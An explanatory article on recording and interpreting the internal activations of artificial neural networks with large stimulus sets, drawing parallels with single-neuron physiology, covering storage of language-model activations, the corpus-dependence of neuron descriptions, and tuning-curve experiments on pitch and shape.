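# Probing large neural networks with millions of inputs to read out their internal representations

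## Recording from an artificial network as if from a brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the connections between units until the network performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Training does not show how the network performs the task. Researchers can investigate this with a method from brain physiology, in which they present many inputs, record how individual units respond, and infer what each unit represents. They now do this with millions of inputs and every unit of a network.

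The practice has no settled name. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists, used the term "synthetic neurophysiology" for the analysis of a network's responses to large sets of natural and artificial stimuli. Other names are "network neurophysiology", "in silico electrophysiology" and "artiphysiology", the last from a study that measured the shape preferences of units in an image classifier.

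### The physiologist's experiment

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, set the pattern for this kind of work. They lowered a sharpened tungsten wire into the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats and recorded the electrical impulses of one biological neuron at a time while shining patterns of light into the eyes. To map a neuron, they moved a small spot of light, usually about one degree wide, around and marked where it raised the firing rate and where it lowered it. A neuron's receptive field is the area of the retina where light can influence its firing, a concept Hartline introduced in 1938 for neurons of the retina. Most receptive fields in the cortex had excitatory and inhibitory parts, often arranged as a long narrow strip flanked by areas with the opposite effect.

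They then varied one property of the stimulus and held the rest fixed. For one biological neuron, they rotated a slit of light, one degree by eight, about the centre of the receptive field. A vertical slit drove the neuron strongly and a horizontal slit produced no response, even though a small spot on the same centre produced a weak one. Responses appeared as the slit approached vertical and rose rapidly to a maximum. A plot of such responses against the slit's angle is a tuning curve. The map of the receptive field explains the curve's shape, because a vertical slit lies along the excitatory strip, whereas a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory flanks, so the effects cancel.

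Hubel and Wiesel's work was slow. They recorded several hundred biological neurons but based their findings on 45, each of which they observed for two to nine hours. The work also depended heavily on the choice of stimulus. At first they showed circular spots and got no response. Then one day in 1958, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts, a biological neuron fired "like a machine gun" while they were sliding a black dot into the projecting instrument. It was responding mainly to the edge of the glass slide, which cast a moving line of shadow on the retina. A biological neuron that responds to lines seems unresponsive if an experimenter shows it only dots, and the same is true of a unit in an artificial network.

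### Units, layers and activations

The artificial counterpart is far simpler than a biological neuron. A unit multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

The result *y* is the unit's activation, a single number that stands in for a firing rate. A popular choice of *f* is the rectified linear function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function must be nonlinear, because if every unit only passed on its weighted sum, a single stage could compute the same function as the whole network.

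Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layers before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write a whole layer as *r*⁽ˡ⁾ = *f*(*W*⁽ˡ⁾*r*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *b*⁽ˡ⁾), where *r*⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations in layer *l* and *W*⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights leading into it. Recording from a layer means saving *r*⁽ˡ⁾, which the computer has to calculate anyway.

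Most of the early work on vision used convolutional networks. In their lower layers, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network repeats the same weights at every position in the image. The units that share a set of weights form a feature map, which detects one pattern wherever it occurs. In the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, a feature map in the second layer has 27 × 27 units, so 729 units detect the same pattern at different positions. As in physiology, the part of the image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. Physiologists have to find the borders of a neuron's receptive field by trial, but in a network they can be worked out from the connections between layers. The receptive field grows from layer to layer until, near the output, it covers the whole image. The connections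 give only its outer limit, so experiments are still needed to find which patterns inside it matter.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its own results to it. Part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and in a model that predicts the next word these can only be earlier ones. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feedforward block, works on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing *x* for one token's residual stream, the usual form is

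*h* = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), and then *x* becomes *x* + *W*₂*h* + *b*₂.

The entries of *h* are hidden units, which researchers call the neurons of a language model. Because the weights are the same at every token, each neuron has one activation per token of a text, much as a feature map has one per position in an image. Attention can bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text, so a neuron has no small receptive field, and its stimulus is a token together with everything before it.

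### What full access gives, and what it leaves undone

People often call artificial networks both transparent and opaque. They are transparent in that researchers can access their internals, and Olah (2021) listed the forms this access takes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Olah studies the internals of artificial networks and claims little knowledge of neuroscience, but the contrasts in the essay are mostly plain facts about the two kinds of experiment.

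Once a network's training is over, an experimenter can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as computing time allows, commonly millions of natural ones. The recording adds no noise and the units do not tire. If a stimulus left out of the first session later seems important, the experimenter can test it on the same, unchanged units. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of their units at each step and has to be turned off before recording.

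Researchers can also read an artificial network's weights, which give the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which biological neurons connect to which, but even a complete graph would lack this information. Weight sharing also reduces the number of distinct neurons to study. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons of the human primary visual cortex with the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, which have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for a person to study every one. The argument from weight sharing transfers poorly to large language models, which share weights across tokens but still have hundreds of thousands of distinct neurons or more.

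An experimenter can also easily intervene by setting an activation to any value, including zero, or changing a single weight, and then observe the effects downstream. Optogenetics, a comparable tool in neuroscience, uses light to silence biological neurons or make them fire, but it does not give similar control over the strengths of individual connections.

Olah's last main contrast is that researchers can all study the same artificial network. Two laboratories that study the same species still study different brains, and a laboratory soon loses the biological neurons it has recorded, because electrodes have to come out and animals die. Anyone can load the standard copy of InceptionV1 and check that unit 4c:447 responds to cars. Olah describes thousands of such "footholds", units that researchers share and can build on. This requires public weights. Many developers of commercial language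 models keep theirs private, which gives outsiders less access to those models than a physiologist has to an animal's brain.

Recording a network's activity does not amount to understanding it. The 2012 ImageNet winner has about 650,000 units, and its training set held 1.2 million images. One pass through the images yields some 780 billion activations. All of them are available to researchers, but they carry no labels for what they represent. Yang and Wang treat a trained network as the prerequisite for an analysis, because success at a task does not show how the network achieves it. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke describe the analysis of recorded representations as a problem shared by machine learning and neuroscience.

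In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) points out that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their standard analyses are effective at quickly finding the phenomena of interest, and proposes testing those analyses on artificial networks. Artificial networks are attractive for this because the experimenter can check an interpretation against the weights and by intervening on the network. Given how little evidence there is, anyone who borrows a method from physiology should also expect to validate it again.

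A deeper doubt is whether a short explanation exists at all. Kriegeskorte considers the objection that a network model of the brain merely replaces one impenetrable system with another. He replies that the artificial system is much easier to experiment on, but also that intelligence may need so much detailed knowledge of the world that no formula or brief description can capture it. If so, even a completely successful programme of recording would produce something more like a long catalogue than a theory.

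### Hidden units beside cortical recordings

Researchers began comparing units with biological neurons while networks were still tiny. In 1988, David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained a network on a problem the brain must solve whenever a person reaches for something they see. Each eye movement shifts the object's image on the retina, so to guide the hand, the brain must combine the position of the image with the position of the eyes. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes the network alongside recordings from biological neurons.

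The recordings came from area 7a, in the parietal cortex of monkeys. With the animal's head fixed, the experimenters flashed a stimulus at the same place on the retina while the animal looked in nine different directions. The response changed with the direction of gaze. They described it as a product,

*A* = *G*(*e*ₓ, *e*ᵧ) × *W*(*r*ₓ, *r*ᵧ),

where *W* is the response to a stimulus at retinal position *r* and *G* is a gain that depends on eye position *e*. In just over half of the cases *G* was a tilted plane, or close to one: the further the animal looked in some direction, the stronger the response. No single biological neuron gave the position of the stimulus relative to the head regardless of where the eyes pointed. Only the population as a whole held that information.

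The network received the retinal position through a ten-by-ten grid of input units and the eye position through four more, and had to output the position relative to the head. After about 1,000 training trials, its error was smaller than the eight-degree spacing of the grid. The training did not reward resemblance to the monkey's neurons. The experimenters then gave the hidden units the same test as the monkey, mapping the visual field at nine eye positions. As in the monkey, the receptive fields stayed fixed on the retina while the strength of the response varied with eye position, usually along a plane.

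Zipser later wrote that this was unexpected, and that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the biological neurons in the area. But the network never produced gain fields with a peak in the middle, which Andersen and Zipser had found in 22 percent of their biological neurons, and the most irregular receptive fields in the monkey looked more like those of the network before training than after it. Part of the fit came from running several versions of the model. Versions with trainable biases, with fixed biases and with a different output code each reproduced a different relation between background activity and visual response, and each relation matched a different share of the recordings. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, calls the work the first quantitative comparison between an artificial network and single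 biological neurons, though Andersen and Zipser called their comparison of receptive fields qualitative.

A second study from the same year used the comparison to challenge how physiologists inferred a neuron's function from its receptive field. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading, the gradual change from light to dark. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those measured in the visual cortex. Physiologists commonly took cells with such fields for detectors of bars and edges, but this network was trained to recover curvature, and nobody had connected such fields with shading before.

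The network has the same kind of receptive fields as the visual cortex, but its known purpose is something other than detecting bars. A neuron that responds best to a bar is therefore not necessarily there to detect bars. This does not establish that the biological neurons compute shape from shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also look at a unit's outgoing connections to later stages, which they named its projective field. This was mostly not possible in the cortex in 1988, but an artificial network's outgoing weights are stored in the same file as its incoming ones.

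### Kriegeskorte's warnings about pictures of units

By 2015 networks could recognise a thousand kinds of object, and researchers had begun to publish pictures of what activates their units. Kriegeskorte reprinted one such figure, which showed 20 units from five layers. Units in the early layers responded most to edges, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex. Those further up responded most to slightly more complex features such as curves, and those in the highest layers to parts of objects or whole objects. Some units in the 2012 network appeared selective for faces or text, although neither was one of its training categories. Kriegeskorte accepted the trend but gave two warnings about the pictures.

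No single image can fully describe a deep unit. A rectified unit in the first layer has a template, which is its own weights laid out as an image, so its activation depends only on how well the stimulus matches them. This is no longer true in the second layer. Take two first-layer units without biases, one with weights *w* for an edge that is light on the left, the other with the reverse, −*w*. A second-layer unit that adds their activations computes max(0, *w*·*x*) + max(0, −*w*·*x*), which equals |*w*·*x*|. It responds equally to the edge and to its photographic negative, but it does not respond to the average of those two images, which is a uniform grey. With several more layers, the variety of effective stimuli grows. In Kriegeskorte's view it has to, since a task that templates could solve would not need a deep network. A picture therefore shows what drove the unit in one particular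 image, and learning the unit's selectivity requires looking at many images that drive it.

Kriegeskorte also warned that the 20 units in the figure were chosen because they fitted the expectation that units have interpretable preferences, and that such units might be the exception. It was also unclear whether the network relies on them. The meaningful quantities could be weighted combinations of many units, each of which responds weakly and shows no clear preference when examined alone. Even when a unit does seem to respond to eyes or faces, he thought, the verbal label can exaggerate how sharply the unit separates one category from another and how much of the information is in that one unit.

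## Choosing the inputs and storing the responses

A recording contains only the responses to the inputs presented, so researchers choose the inputs first. They then have to decide where in the network to record and how much to keep, because a large model produces far more numbers than most laboratories can store.

### Natural, parametric and generated stimuli

Most large recordings use natural stimuli, meaning photographs or texts that people made for other purposes. Researchers can start without a hypothesis and may find that a unit responds to something nobody would have thought to test. The recording also shows how often the unit responds this way to ordinary input. But properties of natural stimuli tend to occur together. If nearly every photograph of a cow also contains grass, researchers cannot tell from the strongest responses whether a unit responds to cows or to brown shapes on a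 green background.

Parametric stimuli vary in one property while the rest stay fixed, like the slit of light that Hubel and Wiesel rotated. They can separate properties that usually occur together, such as a cow and the grass it stands on, and they yield a tuning curve. But they test only the properties that the researcher thought to vary.

In activation maximization, an optimizer generates a stimulus by altering an input step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. This can produce inputs that no dataset contains, but they may not resemble anything the network processes in use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, cites studies suggesting that natural examples may be better for interpretation, but it also warns that a biased dataset can produce misleading explanations.

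A chat model's natural input includes its own answers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 models on text similar to their training data. For the chat versions, they took users' prompts from two public collections, had each model write its own replies, and recorded its activations on those conversations.

### From a passage of text to a list of activations

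In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) recorded every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Their inputs were ten billion tokens of web text and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots.

Choi and colleagues cut this material into passages of at most 95 tokens. In a web passage, the first 30 tokens are the standard opening of a Llama chat and the other 65 come from the page, so the model receives the text as a user's message. Passages this short cannot reveal a neuron that responds only after a thousand tokens of context. They divided the passages into three equal parts, one for finding patterns and two for testing them on text not used to find them.

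The network then processes each passage in a forward pass, a single calculation from input to output that covers all the passage's tokens at once. To capture the activations, a researcher attaches a small function, called a hook, to a layer, and the hook copies the layer's output each time the network runs. Each neuron yields up to 95 numbers per passage, and Choi and colleagues ranked the passages by the largest of them. In image networks, taking the maximum over a feature map similarly reduces hundreds of numbers to one. The maximum shows how strongly the pattern appeared in the stimulus but not how often.

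Llama's neurons need two rankings, because they differ from the simple form *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁). Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums,

*a* = SiLU(*w*₁·*z*) × (*w*₂·*z*),

where *z* is the residual stream as the MLP block receives it and SiLU is a smooth relative of the rectified linear function. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. One neuron had its largest positive activations on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and its largest negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. A list of the highest values alone would have missed the second group.

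Where a response is recorded matters as much as its sign. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) recorded activations at three points in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after that block. None of these recordings lists the activations of individual neurons. The MLP output comes after multiplication by *W*₂, so each of its numbers mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. *Gemma Scope* also left out padding tokens and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

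Recording becomes harder when a model is too large for one processor or generates its own text. Software for running such models packs tokens from many users' requests into one forward pass, so a recording tool must track which activations belong to which request. *vLLM Lens*, a tool from 2026, does this by reading the token boundaries of each request, then moves the activations to ordinary memory and compresses them without loss. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that captures activations from several layers in a single pass while a model spread over several processors generates text. It records one list of numbers per layer for each generated token. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of models that write out long chains of reasoning, generation and recording still took several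 weeks to months, and saving the internal states during generation was the slowest part.

### How much there is to store

AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, produces 780 billion activations on its training images. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

A language model produces a new set of activations at every token. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B produce 0.92 megabytes of activations per token, while the token itself takes up only a few bytes. A billion tokens give about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ activations, or 0.92 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Choi and colleagues used ten times as many tokens of web text.

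The residual stream of one layer is much smaller, but storing it still takes a lot of space. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports 8 kilobytes of activations per token in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4,096 times the two bytes needed for the text. The project used activations to train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It generated the activations during training instead of storing them in advance. The language model filled a buffer with activations, the sparse autoencoder trained on them in random order, and the language model refilled the buffer whenever half of them had been used.

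Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk instead. At four bytes per number, the activations for eight billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes for one recording point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. All recording points and layers of this model and Gemma 2 2B took 17 pebibytes, and the whole project took about 20 (a pebibyte is 13 percent more than a petabyte). They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once. This advantage depends on reusing the recordings, which they did by training many sparse autoencoders with different settings on the same data. Recomputing is better when the settings are fixed in advance, disk space is limited or disks are slow. Training a single sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

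Storage needs have kept growing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the successor project, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models need more storage because they have more units and also require more stimuli. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that large models encode more concepts and finer distinctions, so sparse autoencoders need more and richer data to capture them.

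*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training a related kind of network, reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6 by saving each activation as an 8-bit integer, with a scale factor for each layer, and then compressing the files. This helps with a dataset of several terabytes, but a petabyte would still be too much for most laboratories to store.

### Keeping summaries

A researcher who wants to know what single neurons respond to can discard nearly all of the activations. The table estimates the storage needed for all the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B over a billion tokens. It assumes that a saved passage takes 198 bytes, made up of 95 two-byte activations and an eight-byte address for finding the text.

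| What the researcher keeps | Size | What it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 917 terabytes | Any question about these tokens |
| 20 passages per neuron for each sign | 3.6 gigabytes | What drives the neuron hardest |
| 20 passages from each of ten activation ranges | 18 gigabytes | What weaker responses go with |
| A histogram with 100 bins per neuron | 0.4 gigabytes | How often the neuron responds, and how strongly |
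| Only the text | 2 to 4 gigabytes | Any question, after another forward pass |

The most common summary is a running list of each neuron's top *k* examples, the passages that have activated it most strongly so far. When a new passage activates the neuron more strongly than the weakest example on the list, it replaces that example. If the passages arrive in random order, the *n*-th one enters the list with probability *k*/*n*, so over *N* passages the list changes about *k*(1 + ln(*N*/*k*)) times. For *k* = 20 and a hundred million passages, the list changes only about 330 times. The program never has to hold more than one batch of activations in memory.

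But 20 passages out of a hundred million are the top 0.00002 percent, and much of the neuron's effect on the network may come from other passages. Choi and colleagues found that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations below the range their examples covered, so their descriptions might not apply there. The top examples can also miss a neuron's second use. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If a second use accounts for 5 percent of a neuron's strong activations and is just as strong as the first, the probability that all of the top 20 examples show the first use is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. At 1 percent, the probability is 82 percent. If the second use is also weaker, even a longer list may not show it.

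Sampling from the whole range of activations helps with this. For each neuron of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, OpenAI published the passages that activated it most strongly, random samples from several quantiles, and one completely random sample. A quantile here is a band in the ranking, such as the passages between the top 10 and the top 20 percent. A program can use a histogram from an earlier pass to find where each band begins and ends. The completely random sample shows what typical text looks like, which helps researchers avoid mistaking a common feature of the corpus for something that specifically activates the neuron.

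The last remedy is to keep the text and compute the rest on demand. If a histogram shows an odd group of activations, a second run can recover the passages that produced them.

Summaries are small enough to publish. In 2023, OpenAI released data on 307,200 neurons with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public database of model internals, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

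### How many inputs a rare feature needs

Suppose that a property, such as the name of a certain village, occurs in a fraction *p* of all inputs, and that the inputs are independent of one another. One input lacks the property with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* inputs lack it with probability

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*pN*).

If a property occurs in one input in a million, a dataset of a million inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. The chance is 30 percent for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and 0.7 percent for five million inputs. A million inputs will therefore miss, on average, more than a third of all properties this rare.

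One example is hardly enough to recognise a pattern. To expect 20 examples, a researcher needs 20 million inputs, and the actual number will typically differ from 20 by four or five. The formula also limits what a researcher can conclude from finding no examples. If a property that would make a unit respond never appeared in *N* inputs, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 3/*N* of inputs.

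These estimates are optimistic for text because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The name of a village may occur fifty times on one web page and nowhere else, so a billion tokens from a million pages can be closer to a million independent inputs than to a billion.

Small samples leave some features unobserved. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, sampled 300 features of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and presented 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, 258 of the features responded at least once, compared with 215 on Wikipedia. For a larger model, requiring ten examples per feature cut the number of features they could evaluate by 51 percent. The missed features may be among the easier ones to understand, because McDougall and colleagues found that most features in their sparse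 autoencoders respond rarely and that the rarer ones tend to be slightly more interpretable.

More data improves the descriptions that researchers write from such examples, but unevenly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares feature descriptions based on 24 million tokens with ones based on 2.3 billion. The larger dataset gave the best results across layers, especially for predicting which inputs activate a feature, but the smaller one remained competitive. The researchers also picked examples differently in the two conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

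Researchers can find examples of a rare property with fewer inputs by collecting inputs in which it is common. If one input in a hundred has the property, 2,000 inputs give 20 examples. However, the dataset no longer shows how often the unit responds in ordinary use, and it may omit other things that the unit responds to more strongly.

### One unit, several corpora

Work on BERT, a language model from Google that reads a whole sentence at once, showed how much the choice of dataset can distort a reading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and recorded the final layer at a special token at the front of each sentence, which gave 768 numbers per sentence. They call each of these a neuron, although they are coordinates of the model's residual stream and not hidden units of an MLP layer.

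Among questions from Quora, the ones that most strongly activated number 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have reached a clear and confident description of number 221 that failed on the others.

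To see how general this was, annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. They knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. For 25 randomly chosen coordinates, both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of cases, and each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random sets of sentences showed a pattern only 14 percent of the time. But the figure was 82 percent when Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the sentences by a weighted sum of all 768 numbers, with the weights chosen at random.

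The annotators were therefore not simply imagining patterns, but a pattern among a coordinate's top ten sentences is no evidence that the coordinate has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four corpora also occupy separate regions, so the furthest sentences in one corpus have little in common with those in another. The annotators contributed to the effect as well, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

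BERT's coordinates may still be meaningful despite this result. When Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation, they found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. This held for 23 to 30 percent of coordinate-word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance, and 1.9 percent of pairs showed it in all four corpora. These patterns appeared only across the full range of activations. The experiment's result also may not carry over to the neurons of an MLP layer. A nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons separately, so the network may come to use a single neuron differently from a random mixture of them.

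Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. A simple version is to count the sources of the top examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile and found that each set came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a second corpus can refute a description that fits only the first, but can't settle the causal question of whether the model uses the direction at all.

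By 2026 language models were writing most descriptions of features, but the results still depended on the choice of data. Van der Ben and colleagues had one model describe each feature and another score how well the description fitted, then repeated the procedure with other corpora and with other random draws from the same corpus. They measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, which would be 1 if every feature kept its score. On Pythia-160M it was between 0.03 and 0.15 across corpora, depending on the scoring method, and between −0.02 and 0.35 across draws. Average scores changed much less, which made this instability hard to see.

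Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, because a feature for programming code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't fit the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text. The ten features that scored best on one overlapped with the ten best on the other no more than expected by chance. With about 250 features in the pool, two random lists of ten would usually share none. The recordings were small, at 320,000 tokens per corpus, so larger ones might give more stable results. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw as the easiest check, and they ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of examples and how they selected them.

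## Measuring tuning curves with controlled stimuli

What BERT's coordinates appeared to represent changed with the corpus. Researchers can avoid this dependence by making their own stimuli and measuring a tuning curve, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with a rotating slit of light. The main difference for an artificial unit is in the averaging.

### From activations to a selectivity index

To measure how a unit in an image network responds to the orientation of a striped pattern, an experimenter changes the angle in equal steps while keeping the width and contrast of the stripes the same. Unlike a physiologist, the experimenter doesn't need to average over repeated presentations to reduce noise, but averaging can still remove the influence of other properties. For example, if the experimenter averages the responses to stripes at several positions for each angle, the curve no longer depends on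 whether a light or a dark stripe lies at the centre of the receptive field.

Finally, the experimenter usually divides the curve by its highest value, which puts units with very different activations on one scale. An invented unit might give these results:

| Orientation | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Divided by the maximum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

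A selectivity index reduces such a curve to one number. A common index for orientation compares the response at the preferred angle with the response at right angles to it:

OSI = (*R*_pref − *R*_orth) / (*R*_pref + *R*_orth)

Here the preferred angle is 90° and the orthogonal angle is 0°, so the index is (4.0 − 0.4) / (4.0 + 0.4) = 0.82. A unit that responds equally at both angles scores 0, and one that does not respond at the orthogonal angle scores 1.

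Researchers can use the index to rank thousands of units, but it uses only two of the six measurements. A unit with an activation of 4.0 at 90° and 0.4 at every other angle would also score 0.82, although its tuning is much narrower. The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. If the orthogonal response were −2, the index would be 6 / 2 = 3, which is outside the scale of 0 to 1. Neurons whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, like those of Llama, therefore need a separate curve for each sign.

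Dividing by the maximum also discards the size of the response. If a unit's activation is 4 for the best striped pattern and 40 for some photograph, its normalized curve looks the same as that of a unit whose highest recorded activation is 4.

### Separating pitch from frequency

Two properties often coincide in the simplest stimuli, so the experimenter has to find stimuli that separate them. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) faced this problem with pitch in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, where they trained networks to estimate the pitch of short clips of speech and music from a simulation of the auditory nerve. Pitch corresponds to a sound's fundamental frequency, the rate at which its waveform repeats. A note with a fundamental of 200 Hz usually has components at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, called harmonics. A pure tone has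 only one component, so its frequency and its fundamental are the same. A tuning curve measured with pure tones therefore can't show whether a unit responds to the frequency of a component or to the fundamental.

Saddler and colleagues therefore presented 11,520 tones, using 2,304 fundamental frequencies between 80 and 640 Hz in five versions each. One version was a pure tone, and the others contained harmonics 1–9, 2–10, 4–12 or 6–14. They sorted the tones into bins a sixteenth of a semitone wide, so each bin held about four tones of each version. They averaged each unit's activation within each bin and divided by the unit's highest response to any tone, which gave every unit five tuning curves, one per version.

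A unit tuned to a frequency of 414 Hz responds to a pure tone at 414 Hz. It also responds to a complex tone with a fundamental of 207 or 138 Hz, because the second or third harmonic then falls on 414 Hz. Its curves peak in different places. A unit tuned to the fundamental has five curves with the same peak, even though three of the versions contain no energy at the fundamental itself. To measure this, Saddler and colleagues correlated the pure-tone curve with each of the other four and took the mean:

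tuning strength = ¼ Σ *r*(*T*_pure, *T*_complex)

Units in the first layer behaved like frequency detectors, and those in the last layer responded to particular fundamentals regardless of which harmonics were present. Tuning grew stronger with depth in all ten of the best-performing networks. This increase disappeared when Saddler and colleagues repeated the test with components shifted at random by up to half the fundamental, so that they were no longer multiples of the fundamental. The units were therefore not simply responding to the average spacing between components.

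The result for the last layer is less surprising given that the layer has one unit for each of 700 pitch classes, and each unit was trained to respond to its own class. The middle layers are more informative because nothing in the training specified what their units should respond to.

### Curvature tuning, dog paws and steeples

The word "artiphysiology" comes from a test of whether units in an image classifier resemble neurons in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway of monkeys. Physiologists had found that many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet the stimuli from one of those experiments. They drew 51 simple closed shapes in white on black, each at up to eight rotations,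 for a total of 362 images. They recorded responses from 22,096 units, one for each distinct set of weights.

They described each unit with the model that physiologists had used for V4. Every piece *j* of a shape's outline has a curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position *a*, its direction from the centre of the shape. The model multiplies a bell-shaped tuning curve for curvature by one for position:

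*R* = *k* · max_*j* [ exp(−(*c*_*j* − *μ*_*c*)² / 2*σ*_*c*²) · exp(−(*a*_*j* − *μ*_*a*)² / 2*σ*_*a*²) ]

The two *μ* values are the unit's preferred curvature and position, the two *σ* values are the widths of its tuning, and *k* sets the scale. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching piece of the outline affects the response.

Many units fitted this model well. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was just under 0.8, and the unit responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. From the second layer on, the typical fit was slightly better than for the 109 V4 neurons, although the V4 fits were better after correcting for noise in the biological recordings. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 percent of the correlations fell below 0.07. In an untrained network, only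 about 14 percent of units had correlations above 0.5, so the architecture alone does not explain the good fits.

When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, unit 113 still responded at 87 percent of its maximum strength, but its pattern of responses across the shapes had almost no correlation with the pattern at the centre. The model therefore described the unit's tuning at only one position. Tuning was generally more consistent across positions in deeper layers, and the four deepest layers roughly matched or exceeded V4 in this respect.

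An experiment on a monkey would normally have ended around here, but Pospisil and colleagues went on to present 50,000 photographs and examined the ten most V4-like units in each of seven layers. Unit 156 in the third layer responded most strongly to the rounded lower edges of light objects, particularly dog paws. Unit 144 in the fifth layer preferred upward points, particularly wolf ears and steeples. They still regarded these middle-layer units as plausible detectors of object boundaries, because the outlines of the paws and steeples match the shapes the units prefer.

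The mismatch was larger in other layers. In the second layer, the texture of a bedspread or a chair cushion drove the units as strongly as the edge of an object did. In the deepest layers, the shapes were weak stimuli. The best photograph drove the selected units about twice as strongly as the best shape in layers two to four, four to five times as strongly in layers six and seven, and more than eight times as strongly in the output layer.

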